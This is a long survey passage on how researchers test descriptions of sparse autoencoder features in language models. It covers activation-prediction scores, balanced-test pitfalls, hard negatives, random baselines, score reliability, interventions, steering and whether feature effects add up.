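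Some recent work on descriptions doesn't test whether they predict when a feature is active. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write a description directly from a feature's direction, without seeing any text that activates it. For 1,000 features that the best model had not been trained on, a judge decided that 56.1% of its descriptions agreed with existing ones on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions. The researchers had filtered out features whose existing descriptions looked doubtful. They acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish that a description is correct, because the existing descriptions are themselves guesses from examples.

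### Guessing activations word by word

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the first widely used test in 2023, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. It is called *simulation scoring*, and it has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the activations of one neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
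2. GPT-4 receives only the description and a passage, and guesses the neuron's activation on every token.
3. The researchers correlate the guesses s with the true activations a.

The score is the Pearson correlation:

score = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ (aᵢ − ā)² )

Here s̄ and ā are the averages. If the true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0, and the judge guesses 0, 2, 6 and 0, the score is 0.94. It would still be 0.94 if the judge had guessed 0, 20, 60 and 0, because correlation does not depend on scale. The score therefore measures how well the judge predicts where the feature is more or less active, but not how well it predicts the absolute size of the activations.

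The choice of passages matters more. Researchers usually mix the passages that activate the feature most strongly with random ones, since a purely random sample might contain none that activate it. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) object that this method concentrates on active passages, though a typical autoencoder feature is active in fewer than 0.01% of contexts. They argue that a description should first of all let a reader tell active passages from inactive ones.

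### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues therefore replaced the word-by-word guesses with yes-or-no questions. In *detection*, the judge reads the description and a passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature.

Fuzzing and detection find different faults in a description. Suppose a feature responds to the word "bank" only in passages about rivers, and its description is "the word bank". A judge can do well at fuzzing by checking whether the marks fall on "bank", but in detection it would wrongly accept a passage about mortgages that contains the word, if the test includes one.

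Llama 3.1 70B wrote each description from 40 passages of 32 tokens that activated the feature. The judge was then tested on 100 active passages, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation range, and 100 inactive ones. Guessing would give a score of 0.5. A feature with the description "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" scored 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. Another feature, whose description began "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which fits a large share of all text, scored 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing.

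The researchers also compared the scores with people's ratings of how well a description fitted a passage. The ratings used a four-point scale and covered 81 descriptions and 700 passages.

| Test | What the judge does | Cost for 100,000 features | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Guesses the activation on each token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Decides whether a passage activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
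| Fuzzing | Decides whether the right tokens are marked | $676 | 0.69 |

The costs are for Llama 3.1 70B reading 100 passages per feature. The lower figure for simulation applies only when the provider reveals the probabilities the judge gives to the words in its prompt, which companies often don't do.

These correlations support the tests less than they appear to. People rated whether a description fitted a passage they were shown, which is closer to judging plausibility than to predicting. Nobody asked them to predict which passages would activate the feature, so the study can't show that high-scoring descriptions would help people do that.

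Descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not score much higher than Llama's, and both scored about as well as descriptions written by a person. Both models date from 2024, but the result suggests that a better writer alone would not have raised the scores much.

The choice of examples shown to the writer made more difference. When Llama saw only the passages that activated a feature most, it wrote narrow descriptions. Using these, the judge was good at rejecting inactive passages but missed many weakly active ones. When Llama saw passages from the whole range, it sometimes wrote descriptions that were too broad. Zimmermann and colleagues found a similar problem when people predicted how units in image networks would respond, because people learned little about moderate responses from the photographs that produced the most extreme ones.

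### What a balanced test hides

Half of the passages in Paulo and colleagues' tests activate the feature, but almost none do in ordinary text, so a score on these tests doesn't mean the same thing as a score on ordinary text.

Suppose a feature is active on 1 word in 1,000. A judge who relies on its description flags 95% of the active words, and also wrongly flags 5% of the inactive ones. On a test with equal numbers of active and inactive words, the judge is right 95% of the time. In a million words of ordinary text, the results are:

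- 1,000 words are active, and the judge flags 950 of them.
- 999,000 words are inactive, and the judge flags 49,950 of them.
- Of the 50,900 flagged words, 950 are active, or about 1.9%.

In general, if the feature is active on a share π of words, and the judge flags a share r of active words and a share f of inactive ones, then

share of flagged words that are active = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Someone who read the description and predicted that the feature would be active on every word that fits it would be wrong on 98 of every 100 such words. Their accuracy across all words would be 95%, compared with 99.9% for someone who had never seen the description and always answered "inactive". The simulatability gain, the measure used for people's forecasts, is therefore about minus five percentage points.

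The description is still informative, because it raises the chance that a given word is active from 0.1% to 1.9%, and a well-calibrated reader would adjust their confidence to match. But a reader can't tell from a score of 95% alone that 1.9% is the right level of confidence. With the same error rates, only about 0.2% of flagged passages would be correct for features that are active in 1 passage in 10,000, the upper limit Paulo and colleagues give.

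Even a perfect score on the inactive passages would not show that the false-alarm rate is low enough. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 3% has about a one in 20 chance of making no errors on 100 inactive passages. If that judge also flagged 95% of active words, only 3% of the words it flagged would be active in the example. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 inactive passages without a false alarm.

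Balanced tests can also favour a description that works less well in ordinary text. If a narrower description led the judge to flag 70% of active words and 1% of inactive ones, it would score 84.5% on a balanced test, well below the broad description's 95%. In ordinary text, however, 6.5% of the words flagged would be active, more than three times the share for the broad description. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based on the strongest examples had lower average scores than broader ones, but their test wasn't designed to show which kind would work better in ordinary text.

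How much this matters depends on the text someone wants to make predictions about. In walking directions, where the feature might be active on 1 word in 10, 68% of flagged words would be correct at the same error rates. But the false-alarm rate would probably be higher there, because walking directions contain more phrases that could be mistaken for ones that activate the feature.

### Hard negatives

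Random inactive passages are easy to reject because most have nothing to do with the feature. Suppose a feature responds only to short walking distances but is described as "mentions of distance". The judge will correctly reject passages about cooking, tax and football, and the error will show only in passages that mention a longer distance, such as a 300-kilometre train journey. If 1 in 200 inactive passages mentions a longer distance, a random sample of 100 will contain none about 61% of the time, and the description will then score as well as the correct one.

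Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi showed in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) that detection scoring is biased towards recall, according to McCann's *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026). Detection scoring rewards a description for covering the active passages but does too little to penalise it for covering others. Ma and colleagues proposed deliberately using inactive passages that are close in meaning to the active ones, which lowers the scores of descriptions that are too broad. Lamsiyah and colleagues add that the counterexamples can then be used to revise the description.

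A description that fails on 40% of hard negatives may fail on very few random passages of ordinary text, because researchers choose hard negatives for being difficult. Hard negatives are good for choosing between two descriptions and for finding what a description omits. To estimate how often a reader would be wrong in practice, researchers also need to know how common such passages are.

### Writing new inputs

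A language model can write new test passages that the feature should respond to. In *Rigorously assessing natural language explanations of neurons* (2023), Jing Huang and colleagues generated such passages from descriptions of neurons. Paulo and colleagues cite this work as evidence that high scores for predicting when a neuron is active do not show how well a description predicts the effect of changing the neuron.

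When a feature fails to respond to text written from its description, the description may be wrong, or the feature may respond to only some of the inputs that have the property. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated these causes by leaving out the description. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short excerpts that activate a feature, and had it write ten similar ones. If the excerpts all mention watermelons, for example, it writes more sentences about watermelons. They define *sensitivity* as the share of new texts that activate the feature. (Bilodeau and colleagues used the same word for how reliably a reader detects an effect.)

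Most features in a million-feature autoencoder trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of their descriptions, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. The test scores don't distinguish these 82 features from the rest.

A standard test can miss that a description is too broad because it takes its active passages from text on which the feature responded. Passages that fit the description but leave the feature inactive appear in the test only by chance, among the randomly chosen inactive passages. A reader relying on the description would wrongly predict that the feature is active on those passages.

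Tian and colleagues checked whether the language model had caused the failures. Annotators, including at least one of the researchers, rated 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature, without knowing which texts had failed. They judged 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the feature. They judged only one of the 62 unrelated. This is good evidence that the features caused the failures, at least for the high-scoring features that the annotators saw.

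One cause is *feature absorption*. Training penalises feature activity, so an autoencoder with one feature for mathematics and another for algebra can reduce the penalty on an algebra text by using only the algebra feature. The mathematics feature then responds to every kind of mathematics except algebra, which makes "mathematics" a misleading description, even though it fits every example that a researcher would see.

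In preliminary experiments, GPT's new texts activated the feature less often when automatically written descriptions were added to the examples in its prompt. Tian and colleagues think this is because the descriptions were sometimes too general. A language model's summary of the examples therefore loses some of the information that would help predict when the feature is active.

The test covers only features that are active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and respond to short excerpts. These requirements excluded 79% of features in the million-feature autoencoders. Features that are rarely active or depend on long passages may be more or less reliable than the ones tested.

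### When the wording changes

A simpler way to make a new input is to paraphrase one that already activates the feature. If a feature described as "mentions of short walking distances" responds to "it takes a minute to walk to the shop", a reader would expect it to respond to "the shop is a minute away on foot" too. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often features still respond after paraphrasing in TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k highest-scoring features for each token and set the others to zero.

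Huang and colleagues trained autoencoders on GPT-2 and grouped the features by how often they are active. Features that were active at least half the time nearly always survived a paraphrase. The survival rate for features active between 0.5% and 5% of the time was 65.0% in the smallest autoencoder and 58.5% in the largest. Since researchers usually increase k along with the number of features, they also varied the two separately. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered survival among the rarer features from 64.5% to 49.7%, whereas quadrupling the number of features changed it by about two percentage points.

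A TopK feature is active only when its score is among the k highest. When k is large, the scores near the cutoff lie close together, so a small change in wording can push a feature below it. Active features nearest the cutoff became inactive 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it. Adding a training objective that keeps such features ranked above competing ones raised the rate at which rarer features stayed active by 8.8 points on new texts.

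Some features respond to particular words and should stop responding when those words change, so not every loss is a fault. The "rare" features here are also more common than those Paulo and colleagues describe, which respond in fewer than 1 in 10,000 contexts.

The two studies disagree about what makes features unreliable. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as autoencoders grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million, and rose slightly when more features were active at once. Huang and colleagues found that size had almost no effect and that features were less reliable when more were active. The kind of autoencoder doesn't explain the difference, because Tian and colleagues also saw sensitivity fall with size in TopK autoencoders with k fixed at 80. The studies might disagree because Tian and colleagues tested newly written texts instead of paraphrases,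 because they averaged over all the features that passed their filter, or because their largest autoencoders had about 80 times as many features as Huang and colleagues' largest. Neither study ran both tests on the same autoencoders, so a developer can't yet infer from an autoencoder's size or settings how far to trust its descriptions.

### One description, many features

McCann points out that a description can be true of a feature and also of many others. He analysed 722 features that researchers on an earlier project had labelled by hand, from Gemma 2 2B and a very small language model, Pythia 70M. There were only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features at 18 places in the two models.

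He measures the ambiguity in bits. If n features share a label, a reader who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to identify the feature, which is 3 bits for a label shared by eight. The average over all N features is

H = Σ (n / N) · log₂ n

where the sum runs over the different labels. For this collection, H is 2.85 bits, so a typical label leaves about as much doubt as a choice among seven features.

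The labellers' notes suggest that features with the same label don't all respond to the same text, which makes the label less useful for predicting when each one is active. Some of the "plural nouns" features are active mainly in algebra, others in scientific writing or in several languages. Each needs a narrower description, but detection won't reveal this if the test includes few passages that contain plural nouns and don't activate the feature. McCann also proves that detection gives two features the same score if they have the same description and are active on the same test passages, which follows directly from how the score is calculated. A high score therefore can't show which of several similar features the description belongs to.

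McCann proposes a test of whether a description distinguishes a feature from similar ones. A judge sees the description and two passages, one that activates the feature and one that activates only a similar feature, and decides which passage fits the description better. If the description is equally true of both features, the judge will be right about half the time. McCann has not yet run this test with a language model. He also suggests dividing a detection score by the number of features that share the description. This seems too harsh, because it would divide the score for "plural nouns" by 101, although the label still helps a reader predict when each of those features is active.

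The 82.1% figure is probably too high for features in general. Nearly all of the most common labels concern grammatical number or gender, so the collection seems to come from a narrow range of topics. McCann argues that automatic descriptions would overlap even more. But the hand-written labels average three words, while the automatic descriptions that Paulo and colleagues print often have 20 or more, and longer descriptions are less likely to match exactly. They could still be too vague to distinguish similar features.

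### Random baselines

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how well descriptions would score if the autoencoder had learned very little. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction used to rebuild the original activations. They trained normal autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and compared them with versions in which they fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or kept it close to those values.

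For each version of the autoencoder, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of 200 randomly chosen features, then used them to judge 50 passages where each feature was active and 50 where it was inactive. Features from the normal autoencoder scored 0.90 on average. Features whose decoder directions had to stay near their random starting points scored 0.88 (0.87 in the paper's abstract). The paper concludes that a high score doesn't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

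The comparison is weaker evidence against the descriptions than it may seem. In the version that scored 0.88, the encoder trained freely, so the features could still learn to respond to sensible patterns in text, and the test measures only when features are active. The limit on the decoder was also loose. Directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so they could turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a target that was initially unrelated. The researchers tried stricter limits of 0.9 and 0.95 for other measures but report no description scores for them.

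The version with a random, fixed encoder is a fairer test of whether the score detects meaningless activity, because chance largely determines what each feature responds to. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. The score therefore distinguishes most random activity from learned activity, though 30% is still a lot for features that nobody trained to mean anything. In a dictionary of 73,728 features, that would be about 22,000 with reasonably good descriptions.

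Other researchers have randomised the explained model instead. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, autoencoders trained on language models with random weights got average scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on real models in several settings. Text has its own regularities, and even a network that has learned nothing produces different activations for different words. An accurate description of a feature in such a network correctly predicts its activation, but doesn't help people predict the network's answers, because the network makes no sensible use of that activation.

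### How much the scores vary

A researcher who repeats a test with different passages may get a different score for the same feature. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this for about 250 features per experiment in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with 160 million and 8 billion parameters. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and calculated the intraclass correlation:

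ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within features)

The ICC is near 1 when each feature's score stays about the same from one run to the next, and near 0 when nearly all of the differences between features in a single run are noise. In the table, the first number is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
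|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of active passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Source of the text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Rewording a description made little difference to its simulation and detection scores, which suggests that the judge was responding to the meaning. Fuzzing scores changed with the wording, although fuzzing had matched people's ratings best in Paulo and colleagues' study. Drawing new passages from the same text greatly changed the scores of individual features. The ten features that scored best on simulation or detection in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, or less.

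A low ICC can also arise because the features are all about equally easy to describe, so that even a little noise would change their ranking. A feature may also legitimately score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code, but the scores shifted even between two similar collections of general web text, where a difference in the type of text is an unlikely explanation.

Averages over many features were much steadier. The mean detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text. But van der Ben and colleagues found that the choice of passages, writer and wording together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of autoencoder did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of autoencoder for less than 7%. A small difference between two autoencoders' description scores may therefore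 be due to chance if it comes from a single draw from a single collection of text. A single description that scored 0.9 may also owe its score to chance, which matters to anyone who plans to use it to predict when the feature will be active.

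## Interventions that test what a feature does to the output

A feature description can let a reader predict perfectly when the feature is active, but not what the model will do. Suppose a network labels film reviews "positive" or "negative" and has two features, A and B, that are both active on every positive review. The later layers compute the label from B alone. The description "positive reviews" fits both features, and on ordinary reviews a person who sees that A is active can correctly predict the label "positive". But setting A to zero doesn't change the label, and the person will be wrong about any review, perhaps a sarcastic one, on which A is active and B is not.

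*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a two-variable version of this case. Two internal values are always equal, and the output copies the second. A straight line fitted to the first value predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but raising it actually has no effect. Researchers have to change features to find out which ones the output depends on.

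### How the test works

Let h be the activations at one layer for one token, z the feature's activation and d its decoder direction, so that the feature contributes z·d to h. The test has five steps:

1. Write down the expected effect before changing anything: which outputs should change, in which direction and, if possible, by how much. For feature B, this might be "removing B from positive reviews makes the label 'positive' less likely".
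2. Run the model on some inputs and record its outputs.
3. Run it again on the same inputs with the feature changed. Removing the feature gives h − z·d, adding a chosen amount ε gives h + ε·d, and amplifying it to a high value c gives h + (c − z)·d.
4. Compare the change in the output with the written prediction.
5. Make an equally large change to a randomly chosen feature or direction, and compare its effect with both.

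Researchers have to make the prediction before they see the result, because almost any change to h alters the output somehow, and once they have seen the result they can usually find a description that fits it.

In step 3, the rest of h should stay unchanged, because replacing h with the autoencoder's approximation would also change the output through the approximation's errors.

The random change shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the network at all. If removing B lowers the probability of "positive" by 10 points and a random change of the same size lowers it by 9, we have learned very little about B.

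Researchers define "the same size" in different ways. Some make the changes to h equal in length. Others make the changes shift the model's output probabilities by the same total amount, then compare only which words become more likely. The second kind of control can't show that a feature matters more than others, because it makes the total effects equal.

### Changes too large to occur naturally

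Suppose B's activation never exceeds 10 on real reviews, and a researcher sets it to 50. The later layers then receive activations that no real review produces, so their response may have little to do with what B does in ordinary use.

Guo and colleagues measured how soon this becomes a problem in GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They predicted the effect of each change from the gradient, the slope of the output at the starting point. For small changes, the median ratio of real to predicted effect was between 1.000 and 1.001. When they added as much of a feature as its maximum observed activation, the gradient still predicted the direction of the effect for nearly every feature. At five times that amount, the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features.

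Strong amplification can also make the model's text repetitive. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 2 2B mostly repeated tokens when they amplified features by a factor of 3 or more. If the repeated word belongs to the predicted concept, a test that only counts such words will record a false success. Testing several strengths, including ones that occur on real inputs, makes this mistake easier to spot.

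### Describing the effect as well as the trigger

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model produce words about war. A reader could not predict either fact from the other, but together they make sense if the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

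Researchers have tested two ways to describe a feature by its effect on the model's output. *VocabProj* multiplies the feature's direction by the weights that turn the model's final activations into a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. This takes one matrix multiplication but ignores what the layers in between do. *TokenChange* amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 random passages, and lists the tokens whose logits change most. GPT-4o mini then turns either list into a description.

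To test a description, the researchers amplified the feature at four strengths while the model continued each of three open prompts, such as "I think". They did the same with two random features, amplifying them enough to shift the model's output probabilities by the same overall amount. A judge then read the description and the three sets of texts and tried to pick the set that matched the description. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

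For features from one family of Gemma 2 autoencoders, the judge was right 49.2% of the time with descriptions written from activating texts, 56.5% with VocabProj and 54.9% with TokenChange. Descriptions from activating texts were better for predicting activation, and combinations of all three methods did best on both tests.

Output-centred descriptions therefore help, but even with them the judge could not tell a feature's effect from the effects of two random features more than 40% of the time. The prompts were also neutral, so the results show what the feature does when someone forces it on after "I think", whereas a person forecasting the model's behaviour needs to know what it does in business news.

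### An agent that describes both sides

Liu and colleagues change features in texts where those features are already active. Their agent, DAFI, uses the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to describe what activates each feature, which words it promotes, and how the two are related. For example, a feature might respond to "cat" and "kitten" and promote "cute" and "lovely", so that mentions of cats make the model's output more affectionate. The agent tests its descriptions and revises them for up to ten rounds.

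The score for the second description rewards it for covering words that the feature promotes and penalises it for covering words that the feature suppresses:

output score = (promoted change covered − suppressed change covered) / (total promoted change)

Suppose amplifying the cat feature raises the logit of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "purple" by 1, and lowers the logit of "fierce" by 1.5. The explanation "affectionate words" covers "cute" and "lovely", which account for 5 of the 6 units of total increase, so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. The explanation "words for an animal's character" also covers "fierce", so it scores (5 − 1.5)/6, or 0.58.

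The table gives results for 250 features of Gemma 2 2B, 50 from each of five layers. Coverage is how often texts written to fit a feature's description activated the feature, and rejection is how often similar texts that don't fit the description did not activate it. A language model rated the description of the relation from 1 to 5.

| Layer | Coverage | Rejection | Output score, first attempt | Output score, final | Relation rating, final |
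|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.230 | 0.682 | 3.94 |
| 6 | 0.952 | 0.920 | 0.313 | 0.714 | 3.86 |
| 12 | 0.948 | 0.900 | 0.276 | 0.664 | 3.92 |
| 18 | 0.904 | 0.908 | 0.338 | 0.719 | 3.94 |
| 24 | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.468 | 0.697 | 4.28 |

Layer 0, the earliest, had the best descriptions of what activates a feature. Its first descriptions of a feature's effect on the output were the worst, scoring half as high as layer 24's. Revising the descriptions nearly closed that gap, but layer 24 still had a higher rating for the relation between what activates a feature and its effect. This is likely because an early feature affects the output only through many later layers, so its effect is less closely tied to what activates it.

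The agent writes this description after seeing which words the change promoted, and the score checks the description against those same words, so the final output scores are not evidence of forecasting. The agent also keeps revising until its scores pass, which raised the share of features that passed all the tests from 8% to 80%. A stricter test would score the finished description on new texts.

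The study compared what a feature responds to with what it promotes, for 215 features with good descriptions of both. The two had the same meaning for 29.3% of features, such as one that responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone". They were different but related for 63.7%, including one that responds to mentions of tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Puglia". For the other 7%, the two had no clear connection. For example, one feature responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst".

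The exact shares depend on judgement. Two of the researchers independently sorted 40 features into these groups and agreed on 70% of them. Even so, a reader who expected a feature to promote whatever activates it would often be wrong.

### Predicting the effect from the weights

Researchers can also predict a feature's effect without running the model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the model's weights to find which input tokens each feature responds to and which output tokens it promotes. The calculation for output tokens is essentially VocabProj. They counted a feature as having a clear meaning if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens.

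About a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 passed the output test, though this share depends on cutoffs that the researchers chose by inspecting examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, the early features mostly recognise words and the late ones mostly predict them. Almost no features in the first layers had a clear output meaning, but more than half did in the last layer. Clear input meanings were common in the first layers and almost absent after the first third of the model.

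The researchers then removed 100 features with a clear output meaning from each tested layer. For each one, they measured how much the logit changed for the token that the weights tied most strongly to the feature. As a control, they removed a feature without a clear meaning that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of equal length. The feature with a clear output meaning had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 for these features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the controls.

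Here the prediction was made before the test, and the control was well matched. But the comparison did not account for the sign of the change, so it does not show that removing a feature makes its token less likely. Each test also used the text on which the feature was most active, where its effect is probably close to its maximum.

Many features change which earlier words the model uses rather than promoting a recognisable word. Liu and Deng identified such features from the weights of the next attention layer, the part of the network that moves information between positions. Removing features that strongly influence which positions the model attends to had a median effect on attention 43 to 2,161 times that of the controls. A list of promoted words would leave these features out, though they may affect the answer.

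### Features chosen by their activations

Researchers often try to find which features produce a behaviour by looking for features that are active when it occurs. Guo and colleagues tested whether features chosen this way have the effect their activations suggest. They used 11 tasks, such as naming a country's language, and chose features with 7,063 prompts and tested them with 1,755.

From the activations they fitted a straight line for each feature, which gives a forecast of how much the output will change when the feature does. They compared this with the forecast from the gradient:

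α = average over prompts of Δ(h) · ∇F(h)

Here Δ(h) is the planned change to the activations and ∇F(h) is the gradient of the output F. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt.

For features chosen by the steepness of their fitted line, the typical effect forecast from activations was about 130 to 400 times as large as the real effect of a small change to the feature. As with features A and B, a feature tends to be active together with many others that push the output the same way, so the slope of its fitted line reflects their combined effect.

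When the researchers removed single features, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, and the activations did so in 17% to 35%. A forecast of "no change" counted as wrong, so the second range can fall below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The line forecast effects using only the feature's activation at the last token. In three of the four models, about a third of the chosen features had an effect where the line forecast almost none, and nearly all of these features were never active at the last token.

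In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method had ranked 39 features for this task by how strongly their activations were linked to the output. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability. Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 40.3%, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. The researchers picked this example afterwards as an illustration.

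They also used each method to choose up to ten features per task, then removed those features on new prompts. The features chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or the fitted lines on every task and in every model. They also had larger effects than those chosen by the method from the Turkish example in three of the four models.

The study proves that more data of the same kind may not help. Like Bilodeau and colleagues' proof about feature attributions, the proof constructs a second network that the reader's evidence can't distinguish from the first. The two networks match on all real inputs but respond differently when their activations are changed in a direction that never varies on those inputs. No statistic about activations and outputs from real inputs can therefore predict what that change will do.

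This limits predictions about interventions but not about ordinary behaviour. The two networks give identical outputs on every real input, so confusing them doesn't make a person's predictions of those outputs any worse. Activations are also useful for finding candidate features, whose effects researchers can then estimate by gradient and check by changing the feature.

### Amplifying a feature to steer the model

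*Steering* means changing a model's activations to control what it writes. Researchers use it to test feature descriptions on a large scale. If "the Golden Gate Bridge" correctly describes a feature's effect on the output, amplifying that feature should make the model write about the bridge.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on Gemma 2, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. The concepts came from existing descriptions of autoencoder features. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0, so a model that only repeats a concept word such as "bridge" can't score well.

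Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning (further training). Autoencoder features were not competitive. They also did poorly at detecting whether a text contained a concept, where one of the best methods simply subtracted the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

The AxBench result matters less for explanations than for control. A prompt can make a model write about a bridge, but it doesn't explain why the model writes about bridges on its own. AxBench does show, however, that someone who used the descriptions to predict the effects of amplifying features would often have been wrong.

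Later papers attribute poor steering to the choice of features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reports that features steer well if the words they promote match what the model writes when the features are amplified. Features whose promoted words instead match the text that activates them steer relatively poorly, even when they look relevant to the concept.

Liu and colleagues tried this selection rule on 500 AxBench concepts with Gemma 2 2B and found no improvement. Selecting features by DAFI's descriptions raised the score by 23.2% over using all of them, but the starting score was only 0.140 out of 2. They note that Arad and colleagues used the larger Gemma 2 9B, a different judge and a different method of setting the strength, so the new result doesn't refute the earlier one.

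In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected and labelled features with a procedure that learns from labelled examples, and steering then came close to LoRA, a common form of finetuning, on AxBench. Some features do have the effects that steering needs, but the earlier descriptions failed to identify them. Finding them this way requires examples of each concept, which autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best method.

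### When several features act together

A person with a correct description of each active feature's effect still has to combine the effects into one forecast, and adding them up can give the wrong answer. Suppose that, on its own, a feature for "good" raises the score for "positive" by 2 and a feature for "not" lowers it by 0.5. The sum for "not good" is +1.5. If the two features together actually lower the score by 3, the sum has the wrong sign.

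Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how often effects add up. For each prompt they took the 16 most active features, kept some and removed the others, and recorded the output. They did this for 384 random combinations. With 256 of these, they fitted a forecast that gives each feature one effect and adds the effects of the features that remain, then tested it on the other 128. Their measure is the share of variation in the output that such a sum misses:

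SAR₁ = (mean squared error of the best sum) / (variance of the output)

It is 0 when the effects add exactly. In the "not good" example, where the four combinations give 0, 2, −0.5 and −3, it is 0.40.

The researchers tested six simple behaviours, such as making a verb agree with its subject, in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The typical value was between 0.015 and 0.082, so adding up 16 effects explained more than 90% of the variation. Including an effect for every pair of features improved the forecast in all 18 cases and raised the average rank correlation with the real outputs from 0.978 to 0.996.

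As a control, they mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new ones with the same total. The original features added up better in every case, but the margin varied widely. For verb agreement in Mistral, the sum left 2.2% of the variation unexplained with the original features and 12.0% with the mixed ones. For comparing numbers in the same model, the figures were 6.5% and 6.6%.

Effects added up less well in early layers, with more features, and with larger changes. In the earliest layers tested, where more of the network comes after the change, the sum missed 11% to 32% of the variation. On the number task in one small model, it missed 4.6% of the variation with 6 features and 8.7% with 20. When the researchers removed only half of each feature's contribution, effects added up better in eight of nine cases.

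Steering was much less additive. The researchers took 16 published steering features for Llama 3.1 8B, each from a different layer, and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 exam questions under 1,024 combinations. Adding up the features' individual effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.587 with real accuracy. Including terms for pairs of features raised the correlation to 0.779. By subject, it rose from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but fell from 0.51 to 0.42 in law, perhaps because there was too little data to fit so many pairs. Accuracy may also be less additive than a logit because it changes only when the model's top answer changes.

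The good results for 16 features don't show that a person could have made these forecasts. Measuring the effects took 256 runs of the model on the same prompt, when one run would have given the answer. The sum also includes the contribution of the remaining activations, which were held fixed, but a reader with a list of 16 features doesn't know what that contribution is.

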